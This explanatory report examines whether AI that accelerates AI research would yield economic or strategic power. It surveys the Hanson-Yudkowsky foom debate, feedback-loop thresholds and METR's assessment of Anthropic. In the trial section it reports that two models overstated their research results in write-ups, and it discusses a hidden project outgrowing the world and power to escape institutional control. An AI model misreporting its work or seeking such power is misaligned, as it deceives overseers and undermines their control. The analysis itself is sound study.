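# Would AI that speeds up AI research lead to economic or social power?

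## The question, and the steps between faster AI research and power

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own AI systems for much of the work of developing the next ones, including writing code, running experiments and finding out why a training run has failed. If that help makes AI improve faster, and the improved systems help more, progress could become self-reinforcing. Researchers disagree about how strong this feedback loop is, and at least as sharply about its effects outside the laboratories, particularly whether it would make anyone much richer or much more powerful.

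The argument for expecting large effects starts from the fact that building AI is intellectual work, and that machines are getting good at it. Once they do it better than people, a company can run as many machine researchers as its computers will hold, day and night, and each generation of systems arrives sooner than the last. Their skill at AI research then carries over to research in every other field. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, writes that the first country to reach this point might gain a lasting advantage in global power as well as in wealth. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated a 60 per cent chance that a system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

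Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue instead that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity and the car, and that it will spread no faster than organisations can change. Programming and AI research are only a few of hundreds of occupations, and a hospital or building firm does not speed up because a laboratory has a better coding agent. Someone has to buy the AI tool, check its work, rewrite procedures around it and answer for its mistakes. Thompson noted in May 2026 that radiologists' employment and wages were still rising, though radiology had long been cited as a profession that AI would displace. On this view, a laboratory could double the pace of its research without changing the economy much for years.

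A person could accept much of both positions, because one is mainly about how fast the technology improves and the other is mainly about how fast people start using it. Neither is enough to tell who would end up with power.

### Good's argument, and the dispute over a single project

The idea of the loop is much older than the methods that now make it plausible. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, sketched it in a short piece (Good, 1962). He imagined that engineers would first build a machine with no more potential than a small lizard, and later, for far more money, one to match a human baby. People could educate that second machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would follow.

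The better-known version came in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought such a machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, and Vernor Vinge later quoted this prediction in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

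Good's date was wrong, but that is little evidence against his logic. A more serious weakness is his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine that can design a better machine might make only a small improvement, or take a long time to do it. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress can become very slow even though every step succeeds. Good also called the machine the last invention that people would need to make, without asking how better designs would lead to goods or to power over people.

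The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about that second gap. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their 2008 blog posts on whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky reasoned that natural selection produced brains, and brains produced science, but no animal, scientists included, redesigned the process that had made it, so that process stayed almost fixed. He argued that an AI able to rewrite itself would have no such fixed part, because every gain would go back into the system that makes the gains. He therefore expected its abilities either to stay flat, if it was too weak to improve itself, or to grow explosively, which he and Hanson called "foom".

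Hanson replied by imagining a firm, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying it. From 1962 he planned a computer toolset that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a wide community of builders and users.

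In another 2008 article, quoted in Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Hanson suggested that the world economy, then doubling about every fifteen years, might come to double in between a week and a month. But he did not accept that this growth would be local, confined to one project. In a 2014 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he asked what could give one small project so large an advantage over a world that was already innovating as hard as it could. Better software helps everyone who writes software. A project that hides its advances stops others from building on them, but it also gives up revenue that would help it grow.

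Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would hold as well for a foom lasting two years as for one lasting a week. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but not unheard of. When the two debated in person in 2011, the subject was power. According to Hanson's post *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the motion was that first movers in an intelligence explosion would "quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world" than the pioneers of farming or industry had.

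Both men have turned out to be partly wrong. Hanson guessed in 2014 that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", which was far too slow. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depended mostly on architecture and deep insight, but the leading models have come from large companies whose training runs have used four to five times more computing power each year. The question of locality is still open. Today's leading projects are large, unlike the tiny project Hanson argued against, and they sell access to most of what they make, so they are not sealed off from the rest of the economy.

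### How a frontier model is made, and which jobs AI can take

The design of machines, as Good called it, is now a large industrial undertaking, and cheap machine labour has very different effects on its various inputs. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. To make one, a company first gathers and filters data, mostly text and code. Researchers choose the model's structure and training algorithm, testing variations at small scale. In the main training run, thousands of specialised chips adjust billions of numerical settings over weeks or months until the model predicts the data well. Further training on set tasks, many with answers that a computer can check, then makes the model useful for conversation or programming.

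Nearly all of this uses compute, meaning the hardware and time that go into training AI systems, running experiments and operating finished models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments. The experiments improve algorithmic efficiency, which means that a model needs less compute to reach a given level of ability. Between 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and 2026, better algorithms alone cut the compute needed to train a model of GPT-2's ability by a factor of about 700.

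Labour is the part of AI R&D that AI can take over, where AI R&D means the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro in 2026, divides this labour into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting results and choosing what to try next. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase.

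Research is further behind, though not uniformly. In one trial, Anthropic gave agents running on Claude the open problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed roughly 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic's staff still have their largest advantage in choosing what to work on and deciding what should count as success.

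Better software can get more work out of each chip, but it doesn't increase the number of chips. AI can produce some kinds of data quickly, such as millions of graded practice problems in programming, but evidence about how a business or a patient fares over years still takes years to collect.

### What the terms mean

The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, but writers use the term in incompatible senses. Two researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, classified these uses. Some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI to the building of AI. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark mean a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects that Yudkowsky in 2008 meant only a single AI rewriting the algorithm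 it runs on, and that a company using AI researchers to train a new model is doing something else.

In the loosest sense of the term, recursive self-improvement has been under way for years, but Anthropic stated in June 2026 that it had not reached the fully autonomous kind. A claim that it has "begun" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the speaker is using. Most current usage shares only the idea that AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more, and this does not imply that the process runs away.

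Self-sustaining acceleration is the more exact idea. It means AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. Whether it happens depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another. In the simplest loop, better algorithms make a model more capable, and a more capable model finds further improvements to algorithms at a higher rate. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of this loop by multiplying the elasticities of its steps, so that one feeble step enfeebles the whole. They then add a term for the way past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself when

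(effect of past discoveries on new ones) + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on new discoveries) > 1.

Two invented totals show why the threshold is one. If the total is 0.5, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the amount of new improvement per year by about 41 per cent. That is less than the doubling of the base, so the percentage growth rate falls by 29 per cent and progress fades. If the total is 1.2, the yearly improvement rises by 130 per cent, so the growth rate rises by about 15 per cent and the next doubling comes sooner. Handing all of AI R&D to machines does not by itself put the total above one, a step Good skipped when he wrote "unquestionably". In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the real loop was below the threshold but strengthening.

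An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter mathematical definition, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time, but a government or a rival company would have reason to worry long before that point. An acceleration can sustain itself and still be too gradual to count as an explosion. Another could compress several years' progress into a few months and then stall, because AI had improved the easy parts of the process but not a hard part.

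### Two routes from capability to power

All these terms describe what AI systems can do and how quickly that changes. Power belongs to whoever controls the systems, and there are at least two kinds. Economic power is the ability to raise output, earn large revenues or command resources. Strategic power is the ability to coerce or outmanoeuvre rivals and institutions, or to escape their control, whatever one's share of output. For example, a large supermarket chain has a good deal of economic power but almost no strategic power, while a poor state with nuclear weapons is nearly the opposite.

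The economic route is long:

research speed → narrow capability → broad capability → deployment → output

Faster research first yields narrow capability, which is skill at the tasks that improve AI itself and at similar tasks whose results a computer can check. Making a training program run faster is one such task, since a clock and a few tests are enough to check the result. Broad capability is skill across the wide range of work that the economy pays for, much of which a computer can't check in this way. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that gains on checkable tasks such as code do not show that models are advancing in the other ways they would need. Cunningham and colleagues build the same possibility into a model in which the feedback loop runs entirely through narrow capability. Broad capability contributes nothing to the loop, so algorithmic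 progress could accelerate for some time while output did not.

Even a broadly capable AI system adds nothing to economic output until people use it. Internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own system inside the company, can begin before any release. Diffusion takes longer. It is the spread of a technology through firms, professions and public bodies, including the changes they make in order to use it. Once the technology is in use, the steps that are still slow limit the pace. Anthropic found that human code review became the bottleneck once Claude was producing more code. The company says the same kind of limit applies in society at large, where more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward an election whose date is fixed by a constitution.

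The strategic route to power can skip most of these steps. In the first weeks of a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Finding flaws in code is closely related to the skills that AI research rewards. The programme's purpose was defensive, but an intelligence service that alone held such a model could use the same list of vulnerabilities to break in. It would need a small staff and compute, but banks and hospitals would not have to adopt anything, and national output would not have to change. Cunningham and colleagues add that under rapid acceleration, a small lead in technical skill could become a large gap in effective capability between companies or states.

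Either the economic or the strategic route can therefore fail while the other still works. If AI capability stays narrow, AI research may add little to measured growth while the owner of the best model for finding vulnerabilities still has leverage over everyone who runs software. If broad capability spreads quickly through many competing suppliers, output may rise sharply without giving any one supplier power over the others, which is close to what Hanson expected. The strategic route can also fail while the economic one works, for example because defenders fix their systems in time or a rival has an equally good model.

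The routes do connect through money. Cunningham and colleagues note that "output" in their model can stand for the revenue of a single AI firm, and that revenue buys the chips for the next round of research. A developer that kept its best systems to itself for strategic advantage would give up some of that income, as Hanson said of the secretive project, unless investors or a government replaced it.

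## How much AI speeds up AI research

The economic and strategic routes to power both begin with faster research, so much depends on how much AI has already sped up research and on whether faster research produces AI that speeds it up further. Suppose a company gives its researchers a tool that doubles their pace but never improves. Progress runs at twice its old rate for a while, then slows as the easier discoveries run out. A laboratory can therefore become two or even ten times as fast without its acceleration sustaining itself.

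### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

To test the condition for self-sustaining acceleration against data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it as a product:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Research effort here includes human researchers and the compute that runs their experiments and AI assistants. The return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that eventually comes from one per cent more effort. When efficiency and effort both grow steadily, the return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For some years, the training compute laboratories needed to reach a given level of ability fell by about two-thirds each year, which means efficiency roughly tripled. Their staff and experimental compute also roughly tripled each year, so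 the return was about 1.

To measure how capability responds to better algorithms, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into a single score, so that models evaluated on different tests can be compared. One point is a small step, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Across many models, doubling training compute has been associated with a gain of about 4.5 points, or a response of 6.5 in the logarithmic units of the formula. The calculation assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as doubling compute.

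Nobody has a good measurement of how much a more capable model adds to research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues work out how large that effect would have to be. With a return of 1 and a response of 6.5, the product of the three numbers passes 1 when the effect exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more point on the index must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

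They then estimate the speed-up each point has actually brought. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies from early 2025 did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, and one trial found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's own engineers estimated that AI made them about four times as fast. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is a speed-up of about 9 per cent per point (1.09^16 is about 4). The whole product then comes to a little under 0.6. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, research effort would have had to grow nearly twelvefold.

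Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures how much AI helps people with their own tasks, and people are only one of the inputs to research. If labour counts for half of research effort, making it four times as productive only doubles the total, so each of the 16 points adds about 4 per cent on average. The latest points have probably added more than the earliest ones, which the average hides.

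The threshold is also uncertain. It relies on the estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of a tenfold yearly gain across all of model development. If effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent figure. But effort has probably been growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. If the same progress took more effort, the return is lower and the threshold higher. In September 2026 the loop looked too weak to sustain itself, but fairly ordinary revisions to the data could change that result.

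### If AI did all of the research

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give numbers that look much more dramatic in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper cites an analysis by Ho and Whitfill that put the return to research at 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that if the return stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

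The two results are compatible because 1.2 to 1.9 is only the return to research, which is one factor in the product that gives the loop strength. Chan and colleagues can compare it directly with 1 because they assume that AI already does all of the research. Under that assumption, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the rest of the product is about 1. People still do much of the research today, and the rest of the product is below 0.6 even if the fourfold self-report is accurate. A return of 1.2 would therefore give a loop strength of about 0.7 today and 1.2 after full automation. A return of 1.9 would already put the loop slightly above the threshold of 1.

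The more of the research AI labour performs, the faster the loop strengthens between those two states. Older estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use imply that one more point on the index is worth about as much as having 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the AI system. If AI labour makes up a tenth of research spending, a point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to total research effort. For a point to add the threshold of 15 per cent, AI labour would have to make up about half of research spending on the higher estimate and practically all of it on the lower one.

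Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on that share. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) has since reported that OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That would come to $600,000 over 250 working days, so AI labour is no longer a minor expense, though it may still be small compared with the cost of experiments.

The historical returns may also be a poor guide because they come from a period when adding research labour meant adding people. Chan and colleagues estimate that a frontier developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers on its compute if AI systems reached expert level at roughly today's running costs. Narayanan argues that ideas become more alike when everyone uses the same or similar models. A million copies of one model may duplicate each other's work far more than a million people would, which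 would make the return on adding copies lower than the return on adding people.

### Code, delegated tasks and self-reports

Most figures that companies publish measure how much work AI does, which is easier to count than progress. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025. By September 2026 the share was over 90 per cent, according to a securities filing that Infobae (2026) described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*.

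The volume of code has also grown. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output under all the standard economic models Kwa tried. Others at METR disagreed. The later filing put the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level. If the two figures measure the same thing, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter. No measure of research progress has risen nearly that much, so the amount of code is a poor guide to the pace of research.

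A better measure would count finished research work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

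Narayanan welcomed the chart but thought people were reading far too much into it. Handing over a task is not the same as automating a whole process, and automating a process need not speed up progress. A year earlier, many people expected software companies' output to explode once AI wrote nearly all their code. Many teams have since reached that point, and by Narayanan's account they ship software only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users. Narayanan expects the same pattern in AI research, where AI will do whatever people can specify as a task and people will do the work between tasks, which is hard to define but still essential. This is a good reason not to treat 26 per cent as a measure of speed. It is weaker evidence that speed has not changed, since a laboratory could have automated the tasks that slowed it most.

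People's impressions of their own speed are not much more reliable. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on how the survey asked, and their speed by a factor of 3. Respondents estimated that the gain in value had been a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027. METR expected gains in speed to overstate gains in value and gave tentative reasons to doubt the size of the answers, so the upward trend is more believable than any single estimate.

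### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From mid-August to late October 2026, a small METR team measured progress more directly. It examined Anthropic's internal performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee survey results, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace.

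The main published measurement compares how fast scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. The central estimate is that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, but the uncertainty is wide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3, while Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed.

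The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers. That drop is large, and part of the doubling may come from how Anthropic built its index. The result also depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. That argument is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included.

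Even the lower estimate is more than some well-informed people had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who has modelled the feedback loop, had predicted an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In an August 2025 forecasting exercise, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective compute (training compute combined with algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8 per cent.

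In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this attribution because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

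Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR's assessment while it was preparing to list on the stock market. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than METR's conclusion, even though a company about to sell shares might well want to appear fast. Its public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI, but one that was less than twofold.

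*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

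METR's work is the best public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but it covers one company and mostly tasks with clear answers. It also does not contradict the finding of Cunningham and colleagues that the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. METR measured a year in which Anthropic was adding people and chips, while self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without those additions.

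### How much of the acceleration came from compute

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that if AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute, and AI researchers mainly affect the algorithms. If each supplied half of the original growth and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, because half of three plus half of one is two. Cotra's own range for the algorithmic speedup is two to three times.

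Researchers also need compute to test their ideas for better algorithms. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of each. Labour then has to become four to nine times as productive for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast on the same experimental compute. Cotra raises this figure to about ten because several months of faster progress have used up the easier ideas sooner than usual. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up from the company's internal models.

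That number isn't comparable to the twelvefold rise in research effort that would have met the threshold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, although the two are similar in size. The internal models score higher on the index than Opus 4.8, so meeting the threshold with them would take a larger rise. The staff are also describing their own speed, which accounts for only part of research effort.

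Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenges the assumption that experimental compute stayed on its old course. A laboratory whose researchers suddenly have more ideas worth testing has a strong reason to buy more compute for testing them. Tadepalli borrows a model from Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI multiplies labour productivity by some factor and the company multiplies its R&D compute by the same factor, progress also rises by that factor, with labour accounting for 55 per cent of the increase and compute for 45 per cent. Applying this split to METR's 80 per cent, AI would be the largest single cause of the acceleration at 44 per cent, followed by compute at 36 per cent, with the other 20 per cent still unexplained.

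The same assumption weakens Cotra's inference about researchers. If compute rose in step with labour, a two- to threefold gain in algorithmic progress would need only a two- to threefold gain in labour productivity, rather than the square of that. This doesn't allow for ideas becoming harder to find.

METR ruled out training compute as the explanation but did not rule out R&D compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a Claude-written summary of Tadepalli's post, also describes the weakest point in the argument, which is Tadepalli's assumption that each additional unit of compute costs the same as the last. A company that wants more compute quickly may have to divert chips from training or from paying customers. If the cost rises steeply, a sensible company buys less compute, and AI accounts for more of the acceleration. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share would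 reach 80 per cent only if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute.

The two estimates differ partly in how they assign credit. If Anthropic bought compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, METR's larger share for AI fairly describes what started the speed-up. Tadepalli's smaller share is more relevant to whether the acceleration could sustain itself, because any part of the speed-up that came from buying chips would stop when the buying stopped.

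### Agents working alone

A researcher with a very good AI assistant still decides what to investigate. Full automation, the case in which a return of 1.2 would be enough, requires AI to make that decision too. In trials, agents doing research by themselves have performed much worse than the figures for code would suggest.

Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

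In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the work's original authors rejected both results. Agents did much better in Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors, where people had set the problem.

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents were much better at some kinds of ordinary research work than others, succeeding at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those in writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they presumably hand over harder ones as the agents improve, so the success rate may understate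 how fast the agents are getting better.

AI models' research judgement is improving too, at least over short steps. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with people's, its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. But choosing the next step in a project that someone else designed is easier than choosing the project, and Epoch AI's trial was closer to a test of choosing the project.

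These failures are consistent with a doubled pace of research at Anthropic. An agent that cannot invent a good training method can still code and run ten of a researcher's ideas in the time that one used to take. But the failures suggest that the company is still some way from having its research effort grow in step with its software, and until then people's choices about what to try will keep limiting the speedup.

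### When experiments are the limit

Even perfect AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. How much this limits progress depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, ten times as much labour with the same compute makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. If instead every new idea needed its own large experiment, ten times as much labour wouldn't speed up progress at all, because the extra ideas would have to wait for the same chips.

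In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how the use of research labour and experimental compute changes with their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. Much depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, Chan and colleagues write, software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion, based on the limited data available. Small experiments may reveal little about what will work at a much larger scale, but researchers can already extrapolate from some very small ones, and AI researchers could look for better ways to do so.

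METR foresaw no significant bottleneck in experimental compute at Anthropic over the next twelve months. Tadepalli attributes this to Anthropic's ability to buy more compute. If so, the finding is reassuring about the company's plans, but it does not show that research would keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips.

Training compute may impose a limit of its own. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, estimate that algorithms for the main training run have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some advances, in other words, pay off only in very large runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which

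capability = (the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute) × training compute

In the extreme case, capability is limited by whichever is lower, training compute or algorithmic quality. With compute at 100, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more until more chips arrive. A burst of discoveries by AI researchers would then go mostly unused. A more hopeful reading of the same evidence is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit huge training runs because their companies were paying for huge runs. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for and found a different kind.

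Progress can also stall because AI improves only some parts of the process. If two necessary steps each use half of the compute, nearly eliminating the compute for one cuts the total only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to check until the remaining parts use most of the compute. A spurt could easily double the pace of progress for a year without starting a self-sustaining process, and Anthropic's public data are not yet enough to distinguish one from the other.

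### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. But Naam argues that, on the best current data, this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Keeping up the pace already takes exponentially more resources, and better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing.

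The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues gives a gap of less than twofold because it uses the engineers' own estimate that they have become four times as productive. If the gap were fivefold to tenfold, each point on the index would add only about 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort, or roughly 30 to 60 per cent in total over the 16 points. That is low compared with the engineers' estimate, but not absurd given how badly engineers have judged their own speed in the past.

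Naam also argued in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's data from inside Anthropic have made that argument outdated. The doubled pace of progress there suggests a stronger effect than Naam allowed for, unless most of it came from extra compute. Naam's point about resources is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic's spending on compute was also rising very fast as its progress sped up. Naam and Cunningham's group both say that better data from the companies could settle much of the disagreement, particularly data on how research spending is divided between people, experiments and AI labour.

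Even above the threshold, each trip round the loop could take some time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyses the most extreme cases mathematically and finds that growth towards infinity in finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. Much depends on the "generation time", which is how long one trip round the loop takes. If the first generation takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of generations fit into six months. But if no generation can take less than a week, only a limited number fit into any year, however large the gain from each one.

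Chan and colleagues note that training runs can currently last three months or more. A company can shorten the cycle by repeatedly training an existing model further, and more efficient algorithms reduce the time needed to reach a given level of ability. Nobody yet knows how much these methods can shorten the cycle. Growth can be faster than exponential without heading for infinity, and a few generations a year, each much better than the last, would be enough to compress years of progress into months.

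## Whether skill at AI research carries over to other work

Even if AI compresses years of progress into months, that progress will be in particular skills. AI research consists largely of writing programs, running them and comparing the results. A system could become excellent at this while hardly improving at running a clinic or settling a strike. Gaining power through the economy depends on broad capability, so it matters how much improvement at AI research carries over to other kinds of work.

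### A loop that runs on narrow skill

Cunningham and colleagues work out what happens when only narrow capability helps to find better algorithms. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms is the same as before, except that narrow capability replaces capability in general. This condition can hold even if AI never gets better at nursing or sales.

Broad capability accelerates only under a further condition, which concerns the pass-through: the percentage gain in broad capability from one per cent better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues add a term, which they call a superelasticity, for how the pass-through itself changes as algorithms improve. Broad capability accelerates when

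(effect of past discoveries on new ones) + (effect of algorithms on narrow capability × effect of narrow capability on new discoveries) + (percentage change in the pass-through for each one per cent improvement in algorithms) > 1

The third term is d log ε / d log A, where ε is the pass-through and A is algorithmic efficiency. If the pass-through stays constant, this term is zero, and broad capability accelerates whenever algorithmic efficiency does. The term is negative if the pass-through shrinks as A grows.

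Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2, as in the earlier invented example, so that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises its growth rate by about 15 per cent. If the pass-through falls by 10 per cent over the same doubling, the third term is about −0.15 and the total is 1.05, so the growth rate of broad capability rises by only about 3 per cent. If the pass-through falls by 20 per cent, the total is 0.88 and the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 8 per cent. A hospital manager would then see AI products still getting better each year, but at a slowing pace, while algorithmic progress in the laboratories that made them sped up.

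Cunningham and colleagues suggest that ordinary increases in the scale of training might be enough for AI to overtake people at optimising algorithms, but not at practical work for which good data are scarce. They find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems.

Their best guess for the superelasticity is close to zero, but it applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose score has risen by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of compute over a very wide range. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes the index among measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. The steady trend is good evidence that returns have not yet diminished on tests of that kind, but only weak evidence about clinics and strikes.

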